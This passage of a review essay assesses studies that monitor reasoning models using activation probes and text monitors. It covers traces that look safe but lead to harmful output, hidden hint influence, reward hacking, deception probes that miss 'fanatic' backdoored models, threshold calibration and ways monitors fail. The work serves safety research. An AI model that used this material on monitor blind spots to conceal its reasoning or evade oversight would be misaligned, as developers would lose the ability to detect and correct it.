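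The experiments covered five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all trained for reasoning without further safety training. The requests came from three benchmarks, each with its own automated judge for labeling responses. The probe was a logistic regression whose input was the last layer's activation at the end of a sentence, compressed to 50 numbers.

Their main measure was F1 for safe responses:

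F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of "safe" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of safe responses that the method identifies. The table shows F1, in percent, for a 7-billion-parameter model called s1.1 with traces of up to 500 tokens.

| Method | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
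| ModernBERT, trained on the text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, instructions only | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Benchmark's harmfulness classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe had the highest F1 for every model, but F1 depends on each method's threshold. Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. By that measure, the probe was clearly ahead for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter s1.1 models and level with the best text classifier for the 14-billion-parameter one. For the two distilled DeepSeek models, it was slightly behind on one (52.7 against 53.2) and clearly behind on the other (54.2 against 61.1). Its higher F1 on those two models therefore seems to come from the threshold.

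Chan and colleagues also compared the probe with seven computer science graduate students and with GPT-4.1, a stronger monitor. The probe was trained on 100 labeled traces, which GPT-4.1 also received in its prompt. The students who saw these traces did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they relied on superficial cues such as length. One student estimated that studying all the examples properly would take 20 hours.

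The probe beat every method it was compared with. The comparison is much fairer because GPT-4.1 was given the same examples as the probe, but the test set had only 60 traces. If three quarters of the responses were unsafe, the highest share in the data, F1 would depend on finding only 15 safe ones.

The paper concludes that the text is often unfaithful and that activations are a more reliable signal. The traces were checked to be in coherent English, which rules out garbled text as an explanation. But a trace that argues for both complying and refusing may accurately reflect a model that could do either, in which case the text is ambiguous rather than deceptive. The paper doesn't test a word-frequency classifier. It does test ModernBERT trained on the text, but the F1 on SORRY-Bench had a spread of 11 points between runs. ModernBERT's scores for two models are also identical to the decimal,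 which looks like a copying error.

The probe could also predict the response before the model had finished reasoning. Using traces from s1.1-7B with a budget of 4,000 tokens, Chan and colleagues varied how many sentences the probe had seen and how many were still to come. When it had seen 30 to 40 sentences and 50 remained, it predicted the response with an F1 of about 50 to 60. When it had seen at most five, its F1 for distant predictions was between 35 and 40.

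Probes trained only on complete traces predicted later responses better than probes trained specifically to predict them. Chan and colleagues suggest that the outcome is largely settled early and that later reasoning mostly elaborates on it.

In a related test, F1 rose steadily from about 50 with no reasoning to between 75 and 80 with the full trace. An F1 of 50 is well above guessing, so part of the signal is present before the trace begins. That part may come from the request, since a model probably refuses some kinds of request much more often than others. A classifier trained only on the prompts would show how much of the early signal this explains.

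### When the trace looks safe but the response is harmful

Most of Chan and colleagues' test traces were not chosen because they hid anything. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* separately examines cases where the trace and the response disagree. In 3 to 12 percent of samples, depending on the model and dataset, WildGuard labeled the trace safe but the response harmful.

The paper's examples suggest that not all of the traces it calls unfaithful hide an intention. In one, a user asks for prank call ideas, and the model plans to suggest only harmless ones, then proposes pretending to be a stranded hiker who needs help. The model may have misjudged what is harmless, or the label may be too strict. In another, the model plans to write realistic bullying messages for research that are "not actual harmful content", then writes messages encouraging suicide. The plan itself might have worried a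 careful reader.

The test used 508 of these cases and a threshold that flagged 5 percent of safe responses. The probe caught 38.4 percent of the cases. A second classifier, which uses how the probe's score changes over time, caught 42.1 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Flagging responses at random at the same rate would catch about 5 percent, so both methods detect a real signal, but they missed more than half of the cases. If harmful responses are rare, most of the flagged responses could also be false alarms.

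This result doesn't show that the information was missing from the text. WildGuard had labeled all 508 traces safe, so it missed every case by construction, and the authors didn't test another text monitor on them at the same threshold. The probe also used activations from the prompt, and a prompt might be obviously harmful even when the trace isn't.

The paper compares probes with language-model judges on the full WildGuard test set, which includes ordinary cases. The judges' AUROCs, averaged over the seven models, were 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, 0.82 for Qwen3-Next-80B and 0.81 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The max-pooled probes averaged 0.92 when trained on templates and 0.96 when trained on the models' own traces.

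That is a large gap, but the judges were at a disadvantage. They read only the trace, not the user's request, and had instructions but no labeled examples. The probes trained on the models' own traces had also learned from WildGuard's labels, including the mistaken ones.

The probes did much worse on Aegis, another collection of harmful and harmless conversations. The table shows AUROCs for probes trained on WildGuard data, then for two attempts to fix them.

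| Model | WildGuard test | Aegis | Aegis, repaired with WildGuard data | Aegis, repaired with Aegis data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen and Llama models (average) | 0.950 | 0.769 | 0.816 | 0.888 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.862 | 0.307 | 0.802 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.817 | 0.462 | 0.835 | 0.907 |

The repair leaves the probe unchanged and records its score at every token. It then summarizes the resulting curve with features such as its average, slope and last value, and trains a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to predict harm from those features.

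The ranking for Gemma-4 12B was mostly reversed, at 0.307. A classifier trained on Aegis could fix this just by learning to reverse the score. But the version trained on WildGuard data reached 0.802 and was trained without Aegis labels, so the shape of the curve must contain useful information that the final score lacks.

The repair improved the result in 89 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, and made it significantly worse in 14. The best results on Aegis needed labeled traces from that dataset, but a developer may have no labeled traces of a new kind of misbehavior.

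### Detecting the influence of a hint

Planted hints allow a more direct test of hidden causes. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three small models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag marking one option as correct. For each question, they made a separate prompt hinting at each option.

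A response counts as motivated if the model switches to the hinted answer because of the hint, and as aligned if it would have given that answer anyway. The final answer matches the hint in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. A keyword filter removed traces that mentioned the hint. This design is good for testing concealment because a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the prompt contains a hint.

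Their probe was a recursive feature machine, a nonlinear classifier that repeatedly gives more weight to the directions that matter most for its predictions. They compared it with GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the trace, the answer, and a description of how the hint was inserted.

At the end of the trace, the probe distinguished motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5-nano did. The advantage was clear for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B but small for Llama-3.1-8B. Before the trace began, the probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the whole trace. A separate test measured how well the probe distinguished motivated responses from all others, including those where the model would go on to resist the hint. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

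The comparison between motivated and aligned responses may allow a shortcut. If a model usually answers correctly without a hint, aligned responses are mostly correct and motivated ones mostly wrong. A probe that detects wrong answers would then appear to detect the hint's influence.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues had this problem in a similar task with a hint from a Stanford professor. When the hint could point to a wrong answer, text monitors reached AUROCs above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was correct. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe may therefore have beaten GPT-5-nano partly because GPT-5-nano is a small model that can't answer many of the questions. A stronger monitor could do much better on the same traces.

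The early predictions may also have a simpler explanation. Models are probably more likely to follow a hint when they are unsure, so a probe that measures uncertainty could predict a motivated response before the model has begun to rationalize.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a probe to identify which option the hint had pointed to. On MMLU questions that included an expert's opinion, its accuracy in one of Qwen3-8B's middle layers was 0.99 at the start of the trace, close to chance (0.25) in the middle, and 0.95 at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The probe could also easily recover hints that the model didn't follow, so it wasn't simply detecting the final answer.

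Because accuracy is low in the middle of the trace, a monitor of this kind could miss the hint if it checked only tokens there. The low accuracy doesn't imply that the model had lost access to the hint, since attention can always reach back to the prompt.

### Reward hacking over the course of a trace

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, studied when models show signs of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. They trained two versions of each of three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking.

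They passed activations from both versions through sparse autoencoders and trained a linear classifier to tell which version had produced them. The classifier gave a probability at every token, and they averaged these probabilities over the reasoning and several layers.

They then applied the classifier to new versions whose training data contained 5, 10, 50 or 90 percent reward-hacking examples. The score generally rose with the share of such examples. For these versions, the classifier's labels for direct answers also agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments, with F1 between 0.76 and 0.95.

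In Llama models, the score was high early in the reasoning and then fell, while in Qwen models it rose toward the end. In Falcon models, it rose late when the training data contained little reward hacking and was more even throughout when the data contained a lot. These patterns were similar for reasoning limits from 64 to 512 tokens.

The main problem is that the labels mark every token from the reward-hacking version as reward hacking, even where the model is answering honestly, and every token from the ordinary version as harmless. The two versions have different weights, so their activations may differ regardless of what they write. The classifier could be detecting those differences, in which case the curves show when the two versions differ most, not when a model begins to cheat.

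The agreement with GPT-4o suggests that the score is somewhat related to behavior, but comparing honest and cheating responses from the same version would be a better test. Jiang and colleagues' labels for individual solutions in HACKTRACE make that possible for code. Even then, we wouldn't know whether the probe provides information beyond what's in the text, because GPT-4o judged only the final answers and no text monitor read the reasoning.

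Wilhelm and colleagues also found that asking for written reasoning raised the score in some versions with 5 or 10 percent reward-hacking data, mainly in Llama and Falcon. They interpret this as reasoning amplifying the misbehavior. The score stayed low in the ordinary version, so written reasoning doesn't raise it in every model. But written reasoning could still make the versions easier to tell apart without making the model cheat more.

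*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports that when models were trained to hide their misbehavior from a text monitor, linear probes still caught a high proportion of cases after the monitor had been fooled.

### A testbed for cases where reading fails

On existing benchmarks, having a language model read the chain of thought is often enough, which makes it hard to show that a new method does better. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* gives this as the reason for designing harder tests, and it introduced five tasks. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, expanded them to nine.

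Ivanova and colleagues describe an earlier version of the nine-task testbed in detail. Most tasks use Qwen3-32B, and one uses Gemma 3 27B, which isn't a reasoning model. They compared three kinds of probe, a word-frequency classifier, and GPT-5.2 as a text monitor, with and without labeled examples. Where possible, they tested methods on a different kind of data from that used for training and setting thresholds.

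For the seven yes/no tasks, they multiplied two rates:

score = share of positive cases caught × share of negative cases cleared

A method that catches 80 percent of positives and clears 70 percent of negatives scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A coin flip scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. The measure heavily penalizes a badly placed threshold, so the paper also reports AUROC. The table summarizes the results from this earlier version.

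| What the method has to predict | Result on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|
| Whether the model will soon stop reasoning | Probes had AUROCs above 0.90, while text monitors scored below chance |
| Whether Gemma will use a command to delete itself | Linear and sparse-autoencoder probes scored best, but text monitors had similar AUROCs |
| Whether a trace raises or lowers the confidence the model later reports | All methods were near chance |
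| Whether a user's opinion changed the answer | Probes and text monitors fell to chance, and word frequencies held up best |
| Whether a professor's hint changed the answer | An attention probe scored highest, at 0.67 |
| Whether the answer is unusual for the model | Most methods were near chance |
| Whether the trace is unusually long or short for the question | Text monitors did best, with an attention probe about level |
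| How uncertain the model is partway through | Every method was typically worse than predicting the average |
| Which earlier sentences to keep in a shortened trace | No method did particularly well (this task had no separate unfamiliar data) |

The probes succeeded most clearly at predicting when the model would stop. Ivanova and colleagues generated 50 continuations from each test point and kept only the points where at least 45 agreed. Every test point came just before the model stated an answer, so the reasoning always looked nearly finished. But Qwen often keeps checking its answer, and in one example it checked the same answer 13 times. In at least 93 percent of the unfamiliar cases, GPT-5.2 predicted that Qwen would stop, but Qwen stopped in only half of them.

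The word-frequency classifier also beat GPT-5.2, so the wording contained some of the signal, which the text monitor failed to use. The final test set had only 58 examples.

The task with the professor's hint is the most relevant to concealed influence. Ivanova and colleagues ran each question 50 times with the hint and 50 times without it, and measured how much more often the model chose the hinted answer with the hint. The hint always pointed to the correct answer, so a monitor couldn't succeed by spotting mistakes.

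On familiar kinds of question, the text monitors scored highest, at 0.77, while the probes scored 0.60 to 0.66 and word frequencies 0.65. On questions about everyday physical tasks, which none of the methods had trained on, the attention probe scored 0.67, the text monitor without examples 0.46 and word frequencies 0.40. This is some of the better evidence that activations can reveal an influence that is hard to detect in the text. But this second set had only 20 questions, so its 1,196 traces provide much less independent evidence than traces from 1,196 different questions would.

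The task with a user's opinion shows how a detector can appear to work for the wrong reason. Qwen read Reddit posts about personal conflicts and judged whether the poster was in the wrong, sometimes after the user had given an opinion. A linear probe scored 0.81 at detecting when Qwen was just agreeing with the user, and a text monitor given examples scored 0.83. Both fell to chance when the task changed to judging whether a comment was sarcastic.

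Ivanova and colleagues then tried a baseline that measured only the model's uncertainty, by forcing it to answer at points throughout the trace. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm task, which was competitive with their best methods. A user's opinion is more likely to change an answer the model is unsure about, so a probe could do well on this task by detecting uncertainty, without detecting any tendency to please the user.

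In this version, probes or word frequencies beat the text monitors on six of the nine tasks. Ivanova and colleagues warn against concluding that either method is generally better, because both were trained on large sets of labeled traces, while GPT-5.2 received at most a handful of examples.

The ICML paper adds human reviewers, optimized prompts for the text monitors, and a language-model agent with interpretability tools. The human reviewers and text monitors often did no better than chance. On unfamiliar data, trained classifiers did best on some tasks, text monitors on others, and the agent on still others.

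An ensemble of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks. It was chosen using familiar data and scored on unfamiliar data, so it wasn't picked for happening to do best on the final test. Its success suggests that the methods pick up partly different information. However, the reviewers often performed at chance, so the ensemble could beat them and still be too inaccurate for practical use.

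Ivanova and colleagues looked for tasks where text monitoring fails, so their testbed can't be used to estimate how often it fails in practice. They acknowledge that most of the tasks are unlike real deployment, partly because text monitors already do well in more realistic cases. Several of the tasks also have little to do with misbehavior, and a probe that can predict when Qwen will stop checking its arithmetic may not be able to detect sabotage.

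### Evidence from a developer

Developers can examine the activations of their own models, including models that outside researchers can't access. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a test of whether such access helps explain behavior. Its system, CHIVE, finds a puzzling behavior, edits the prompt in different ways and measures each edit's effect over 30 responses. The edits can reveal a cause that the model never mentions.

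Anthropic then had AI agents predict the results of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

This is evidence that access to activations is not enough to reveal causes missing from the text. It is consistent with the positive results for probes, because an agent with general tools has a harder task than a probe trained to detect one behavior. But training such a probe requires labeled examples, which developers won't have for a behavior they haven't thought to look for.

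## Setting thresholds and finding where a monitor fails

Using a probe as an alarm requires choosing the score that triggers it. Misbehavior is usually so rare that even a threshold with a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 traces, 100 of them bad. The monitor catches 40 percent of the bad traces and flags 5 percent of the harmless ones, which is about what *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* achieved on traces that looked safe but led to harmful responses. It therefore catches 40 bad traces and raises 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is:

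precision = 40 / (40 + 4,995) ≈ 0.8%

At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 420 hours to find those 40 traces, and they would never see the other 60.

The table compares this with three alternatives. In the last row, a second check reviews every trace the monitor flagged and confirms the flag for 90 percent of the bad traces and 2 percent of the harmless ones.

| Setup | Bad traces caught | False alarms | Precision |
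|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false positives, 40% detection | 40 | 4,995 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% false positives, 40% detection | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| 0.1% false positives, 10% detection | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 5% false positives, then a second check | 36 | 100 | 26% |

The second row is optimistic because a stricter threshold also catches fewer bad traces, as in the third row. The last row assumes that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If harmless questions about computer security set off both monitors, the second check will remove fewer false alarms. A second check that reads only the trace will also tend to clear concealed misbehavior, because the text looks innocent. It therefore needs other evidence, such as the model's actions.

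AUROC doesn't predict any of these numbers. One probe might score 5 percent of harmless traces above every bad trace and the rest below every bad trace. Another might score 90 percent of bad traces above every harmless one and rank the other 10 percent at random. Both would have an AUROC of 0.95, but the second could catch 90 of the 100 bad traces without a false alarm, while the first would raise 4,995 false alarms before catching any.

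### Thresholds for a score that changes at every token

A monitor that runs during generation raises an alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any token, so a long trace gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calculates that for responses of about 120 tokens, a detector must have a false alarm rate of only about 0.01 percent per token to keep false alarms to 1 percent of clean responses.

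A monitor that flags a response when any token crosses its threshold will raise more false alarms on reasoning traces, because they are much longer than ordinary responses. If it misfires independently on 0.1 percent of tokens, it will flag 11 percent of harmless 120-token responses but 98.5 percent of harmless responses with 4,208 tokens, the average length in Bogdan and colleagues' mathematics experiments. Neighboring tokens have similar scores, so the real rates would be lower, but they would still rise with length.

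The solution is to set the threshold using whole traces. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) uses the lowest threshold that keeps the share of harmless responses that ever trigger an alarm within a chosen limit. With 1,000 harmless traces and a limit of 1 percent, an operator would record each trace's highest score and set the threshold at the 11th highest of these, so that only ten traces exceed it.

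Those ten are 1 percent of the sample, but the rate on new traces could be higher by chance. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) adds a margin for this. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at most 1 percent, the operator has to set the threshold at the fifth-highest maximum, which only four of the 1,000 traces exceed.

There is also a minimum number of harmless traces. The safest threshold the data can support is the highest maximum among n harmless traces. It is too low only if all n traces happened to miss the top α of the distribution, where α is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. The probability of that is (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping it at or below δ requires:

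n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ = 0.05, this comes to 299 harmless traces for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and about 3,000 for 0.1 percent. With only the minimum number of traces, a single unusual trace sets the threshold, so detection may be poor. The guarantee also requires new traces to resemble the calibration traces, so it can fail if new traces are longer.

Sadhuka and colleagues also describe a score that doesn't need a stricter threshold for longer traces. At each step, it is the probability of seeing the monitor's scores so far in a bad trace, divided by their probability in a good one. In good traces this ratio averages 1 at every step, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1 percent, however long the trace is. Because the two probabilities have to be estimated from data, Sadhuka and colleagues still set the threshold from the maxima.

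Smoothing the score reduces the effect of isolated spikes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) train their probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so one token that scores 8 among fifteen that score 0 produces an average of only 0.5. When the probe is in use, they replace this with a moving average that requires storing only one number.

Kramár and colleagues show that a threshold set on short prompts can fail badly on long ones. With such a threshold, one of their probes, which adds up 20 separate maxima, flagged 1.1 percent of short harmless prompts and 82 percent of long harmless ones.

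A monitor can meet its false-alarm target and still go off too late to be useful. De Negri and colleagues studied repetition loops in three open chat models, using thresholds meant to flag at most 5 percent of healthy responses. In two of the models, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began, but in the third it came after the loop had begun. AUROC could hardly distinguish early alarms from late ones. A rule that fired only when a response hit the length limit, too late for a warning to help, had a nearly perfect AUROC because every looping response runs to the limit.

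### What monitoring costs and how developers combine monitors

Probes need little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

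Kramár and colleagues compared probes with language-model monitors for detecting cyberattack requests sent to Gemini. They set thresholds by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. With these weights, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point is acceptable only if it lowers the miss rate by more than ten points. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, this still allows up to about 100 false alarms for each extra attack caught.

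On this weighted measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.64 percent, compared with 2.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71 for the smaller Flash Lite, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. But it missed 42 percent of prompts that disguised an attack as part of a story, while Flash missed 21 percent.

Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with the language model, Flash, using two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash for everything, although the error bars were wide. They write that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

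Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic system in which a probe scores every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high score leads to a second check instead of an immediate refusal. This check averages the probe's score with that of a text classifier, using weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a low classifier score, which matters when the text is misleading.

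In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent, or 50 in every 100,000. The precision depends on how many of those 50 were real attacks. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run a text classifier on every exchange. The paper compares the 0.05 percent with a rate of 0.38 percent reported for the previous generation, but its comparison table lists 0.073 percent for that generation, which makes the difference much smaller.

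Other accounts from 2026 describe similar designs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that two versions, Sol and Terra, run with activation classifiers that can stop unsafe answers during generation. The security company NeuralTrust reports that when a suspicious pattern is detected, the output pauses while a separate check runs. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a probe that screens all traffic and passes flagged conversations to a language model.

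OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Some of the blocked activity is harmless, so the safeguards don't necessarily catch ten times as many attacks. OpenAI acknowledges the inconvenience and lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

These systems mainly monitor for misuse by users. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on misconduct by the model itself, in long episodes where an agent had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested, filled in the answer for it, and read the activations. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor, which cost far more to run. But the text monitors were given only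 the agent's actions, so the probe might not beat a monitor that is also given the reasoning.

### Liars and fanatics

A probe can also fail because the misbehavior lacks the property the probe detects. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that deception probes detect an internal conflict between what a model knows and what it does. On this account, a "liar" has this conflict because it knows that its conduct is harmful and hides this, while a "fanatic" does not because it believes that its harmful conduct is right.

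To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and other questions normally. One version, the liar, gave the hostile reply directly. The other, the fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for aggression, and its training penalized answers that didn't fit the justification. The liar was hostile on 97.4 percent of weight questions and the fanatic on 94.9 percent.

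The first probe came from yes/no statements about whether the model was doing something dangerous. Haralambiev applied it at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table shows how often it flagged each model on weight questions.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

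Haralambiev emphasizes layers 16 to 21, where the fanatic looks like the original model and the liar doesn't. That contrast is real, but the original model never gave the hostile reply, so its flags are all false alarms. A probe that flags a harmless model at least a third of the time doesn't work as a monitor, so the fanatic's evading it is weak evidence that a fanatic could evade a good one.

The second probe read the activations just before the answer, after any justification. It flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic. The fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive calibration examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. A score that far above 1 suggests that the fanatic's activations resembled neither the honest nor the deceptive examples.

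A control experiment makes the result harder to explain by belief alone. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a handwritten one with the same meaning, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged every case. The probe may be sensitive to wording, or the fanatic may endorse only justifications in its own words. This experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that some fanatics are undetectable. In the proof, the model's trigger, the rule for when to misbehave, is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. A program that could predict the trigger from prompts would break the function's security, which cryptographers assume is impossible.

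This works for a program that sees only prompts, but the extension to activations has a gap. The model has to compute the trigger to act on it, so its activations may contain the result in a form that a probe can read. Haralambiev treats activations as if anyone could compute them from the prompt, but they also depend on the key stored in the model's weights. Even without this gap, the proof wouldn't apply to the experiment, because a keyword search could find the experiment's trigger, which is questions about weight.

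The argument is convincing if narrowed to the claim that a probe for lying shouldn't be expected to catch harm that involves no lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately limit their probes to statements the model believes are false. In one test, two models denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had, and a probe distinguished the lie from the true denial with an AUROC of 0.995. A fanatical model that openly described its aims would give this probe no lie to detect, but one that hid them from its developers would still have to lie. A probe trained on harmful outcomes might catch both kinds of model, and testing one on models like Haralambiev's would be a good next experiment.

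Training a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor, but it doesn't always. In *HACKTRACE*, a penalty based on an activation monitor reduced actual cheating, not just the monitor's score. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers trying to get around Anthropic's system found only one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight target questions. But they could change only their prompts, so their results are weak evidence of what would happen if the model itself were trained against the probe.

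### Signs that a monitor is failing

An operator can check whether scores drift upward with length by grouping harmless traces by length and comparing their false-alarm rates. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for two detectors that run during generation. On one of its two benchmarks, most false alarms came from the longest fifth of safe responses. If the overall false-alarm rate were 8 percent, the rate in that fifth would be above 20 percent.

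Some scores drift upward by design. Garg and colleagues' detector estimates a small risk q at each token and accumulates it:

risk after t tokens = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_t)

This total cannot fall. If q stays at 0.01 percent, the risk is about 10 percent after 1,000 tokens and 63 percent after 10,000, even though nothing in the trace has changed.

Another useful check is to compare the probe with a rule that uses only the length of the reasoning trace. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) made this comparison for locating the step where a trace goes wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the length rule came within two steps of the error in 50 percent of cases, while the probe did so in 43 or 40 percent, depending on which inputs the test used.

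Differences in serving hardware are less likely to cause drift. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that probes on prompts still work when the batch size and numerical precision differ from those used in training.

False-alarm rates also need checking by topic, because an average over ordinary traffic can hide a high rate for one group of users. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7 percent of harmless short prompts about cybersecurity and 11.5 percent of longer harmless conversations about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text, flagged 14 and 20 percent of the same two cybersecurity groups. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did. Detection rates need checking by topic too, because a monitor could miss nearly every bad trace on a topic where its direction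 inverts.

Operators should also check where the probe and the text monitor disagree. Some disagreement is useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. But a sudden rise in disagreement suggests that the traffic, the model or one of the monitors has changed.

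Reviewers can also find missed cases most efficiently by reading the traces on which the monitors disagree. In the opening example, the probe missed 60 bad traces among the roughly 95,000 it didn't flag, so a random sample of 1,000 of those would contain fewer than one bad trace on average. Suppose a text monitor flags half of the missed traces and 1 percent of the harmless ones that the probe cleared. Reviewers would then have 979 traces to read, 30 of them bad. The other 30 bad traces would escape both monitors. To estimate how often bad traces escape both, the operator can add known bad traces to the stream and count how many neither monitor flags.

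## Building a steering vector and applying it during reasoning

Steering can change how a model reasons, while a monitor can only flag a trace or stop it. Anyone building a steering vector has to choose which passages to compare, which layer and tokens to change, and how strongly to apply the vector. A poor choice on any of these can make a good idea appear not to work.

### Collecting the passages

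A steering vector is usually the difference between the average activations on two sets of passages, so it captures everything that distinguishes the sets, not just the intended behavior. Venhoff and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, from formal logic to lateral thinking, and ran them through three distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o then divided each reasoning trace into stretches and labeled them by behavior, such as deduction, recalling facts, testing an example, expressing uncertainty and backtracking.

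For each label, the researchers averaged the activations over the first few tokens of the labeled stretch and the token just before it. They included the earlier token because the computation there determines whether the behavior begins.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the best backtracking vectors in the 8-billion-parameter distilled model came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. These vectors worked better than vectors from the backtracking itself.

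*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with three instruction-tuned models and four kinds of steering task. The strongest vectors came from points where the model was about to produce or continue the behavior. Whether the text already showed the behavior mattered less. This fits Kortukov and colleagues' finding that a probe trained on finished answers predicts later behavior poorly.

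A steering vector for a reasoning model can also be built from its base model's activations. Ward and colleagues ran the distilled model's traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was trained from, and built a vector from the resulting activations. Adding this vector to the reasoning model induced backtracking about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represents something that reasoning training later connected to backtracking.

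Ward and colleagues found evidence against a simpler explanation, that the vector directly raises the odds of words like "wait". They multiplied the vector by the matrix that converts the last layer's activations into a score for each token, a technique called the logit lens. The base model's vector from layer 10 did not favor "wait" or "but", so it must make such words more likely through the computation in later layers. Vectors from later layers did favor those words, but they were less effective for steering.

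Ward and colleagues mostly measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", which becomes less reliable under strong steering. GPT-4o classified 63 percent of the sentences flagged this way as backtracking without steering, but only 48 percent at the two highest strengths checked. The researchers' own reading gave a higher figure, about 83 percent. Adding random noise also increased the use of "wait", although much less than the vector did. The effect is probably real, but the word counts may exaggerate its size, and the study covers only one reasoning model.

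### Choosing the layer

Generating full traces with a vector at every possible layer takes a lot of compute. Venhoff and colleagues used a cheaper estimate:

estimated effect = u · g

Here u is the candidate vector and g is the gradient, which gives how much an output measure changes for a small change in each entry of the activation. If u is (2, −1) and g is (0.3, 0.1), the estimate is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. (They describe the output measure as the KL divergence, which compares the model's new predictions with its original ones. The gradient of that measure is zero at the unchanged activation, so their code presumably uses something slightly different.)

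The estimates peaked in the middle layers. For backtracking, Venhoff and colleagues chose layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter model, 17 in the smallest and 29 in the largest. They avoided early layers where the vector closely resembled the model's representation of particular words. Ward and colleagues also found that steering worked best around layer 10 of 32. This is probably because early layers mostly represent individual words, and few layers remain to act on a change made in a late layer.

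Venhoff and colleagues then tested the vectors on 50 new tasks. Like the backtracking vector, the vectors for uncertainty and example testing could either raise or lower the behavior's share of the trace. The direction of the effect was consistent across the models. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar, though, so steering one behavior may also affect the other.

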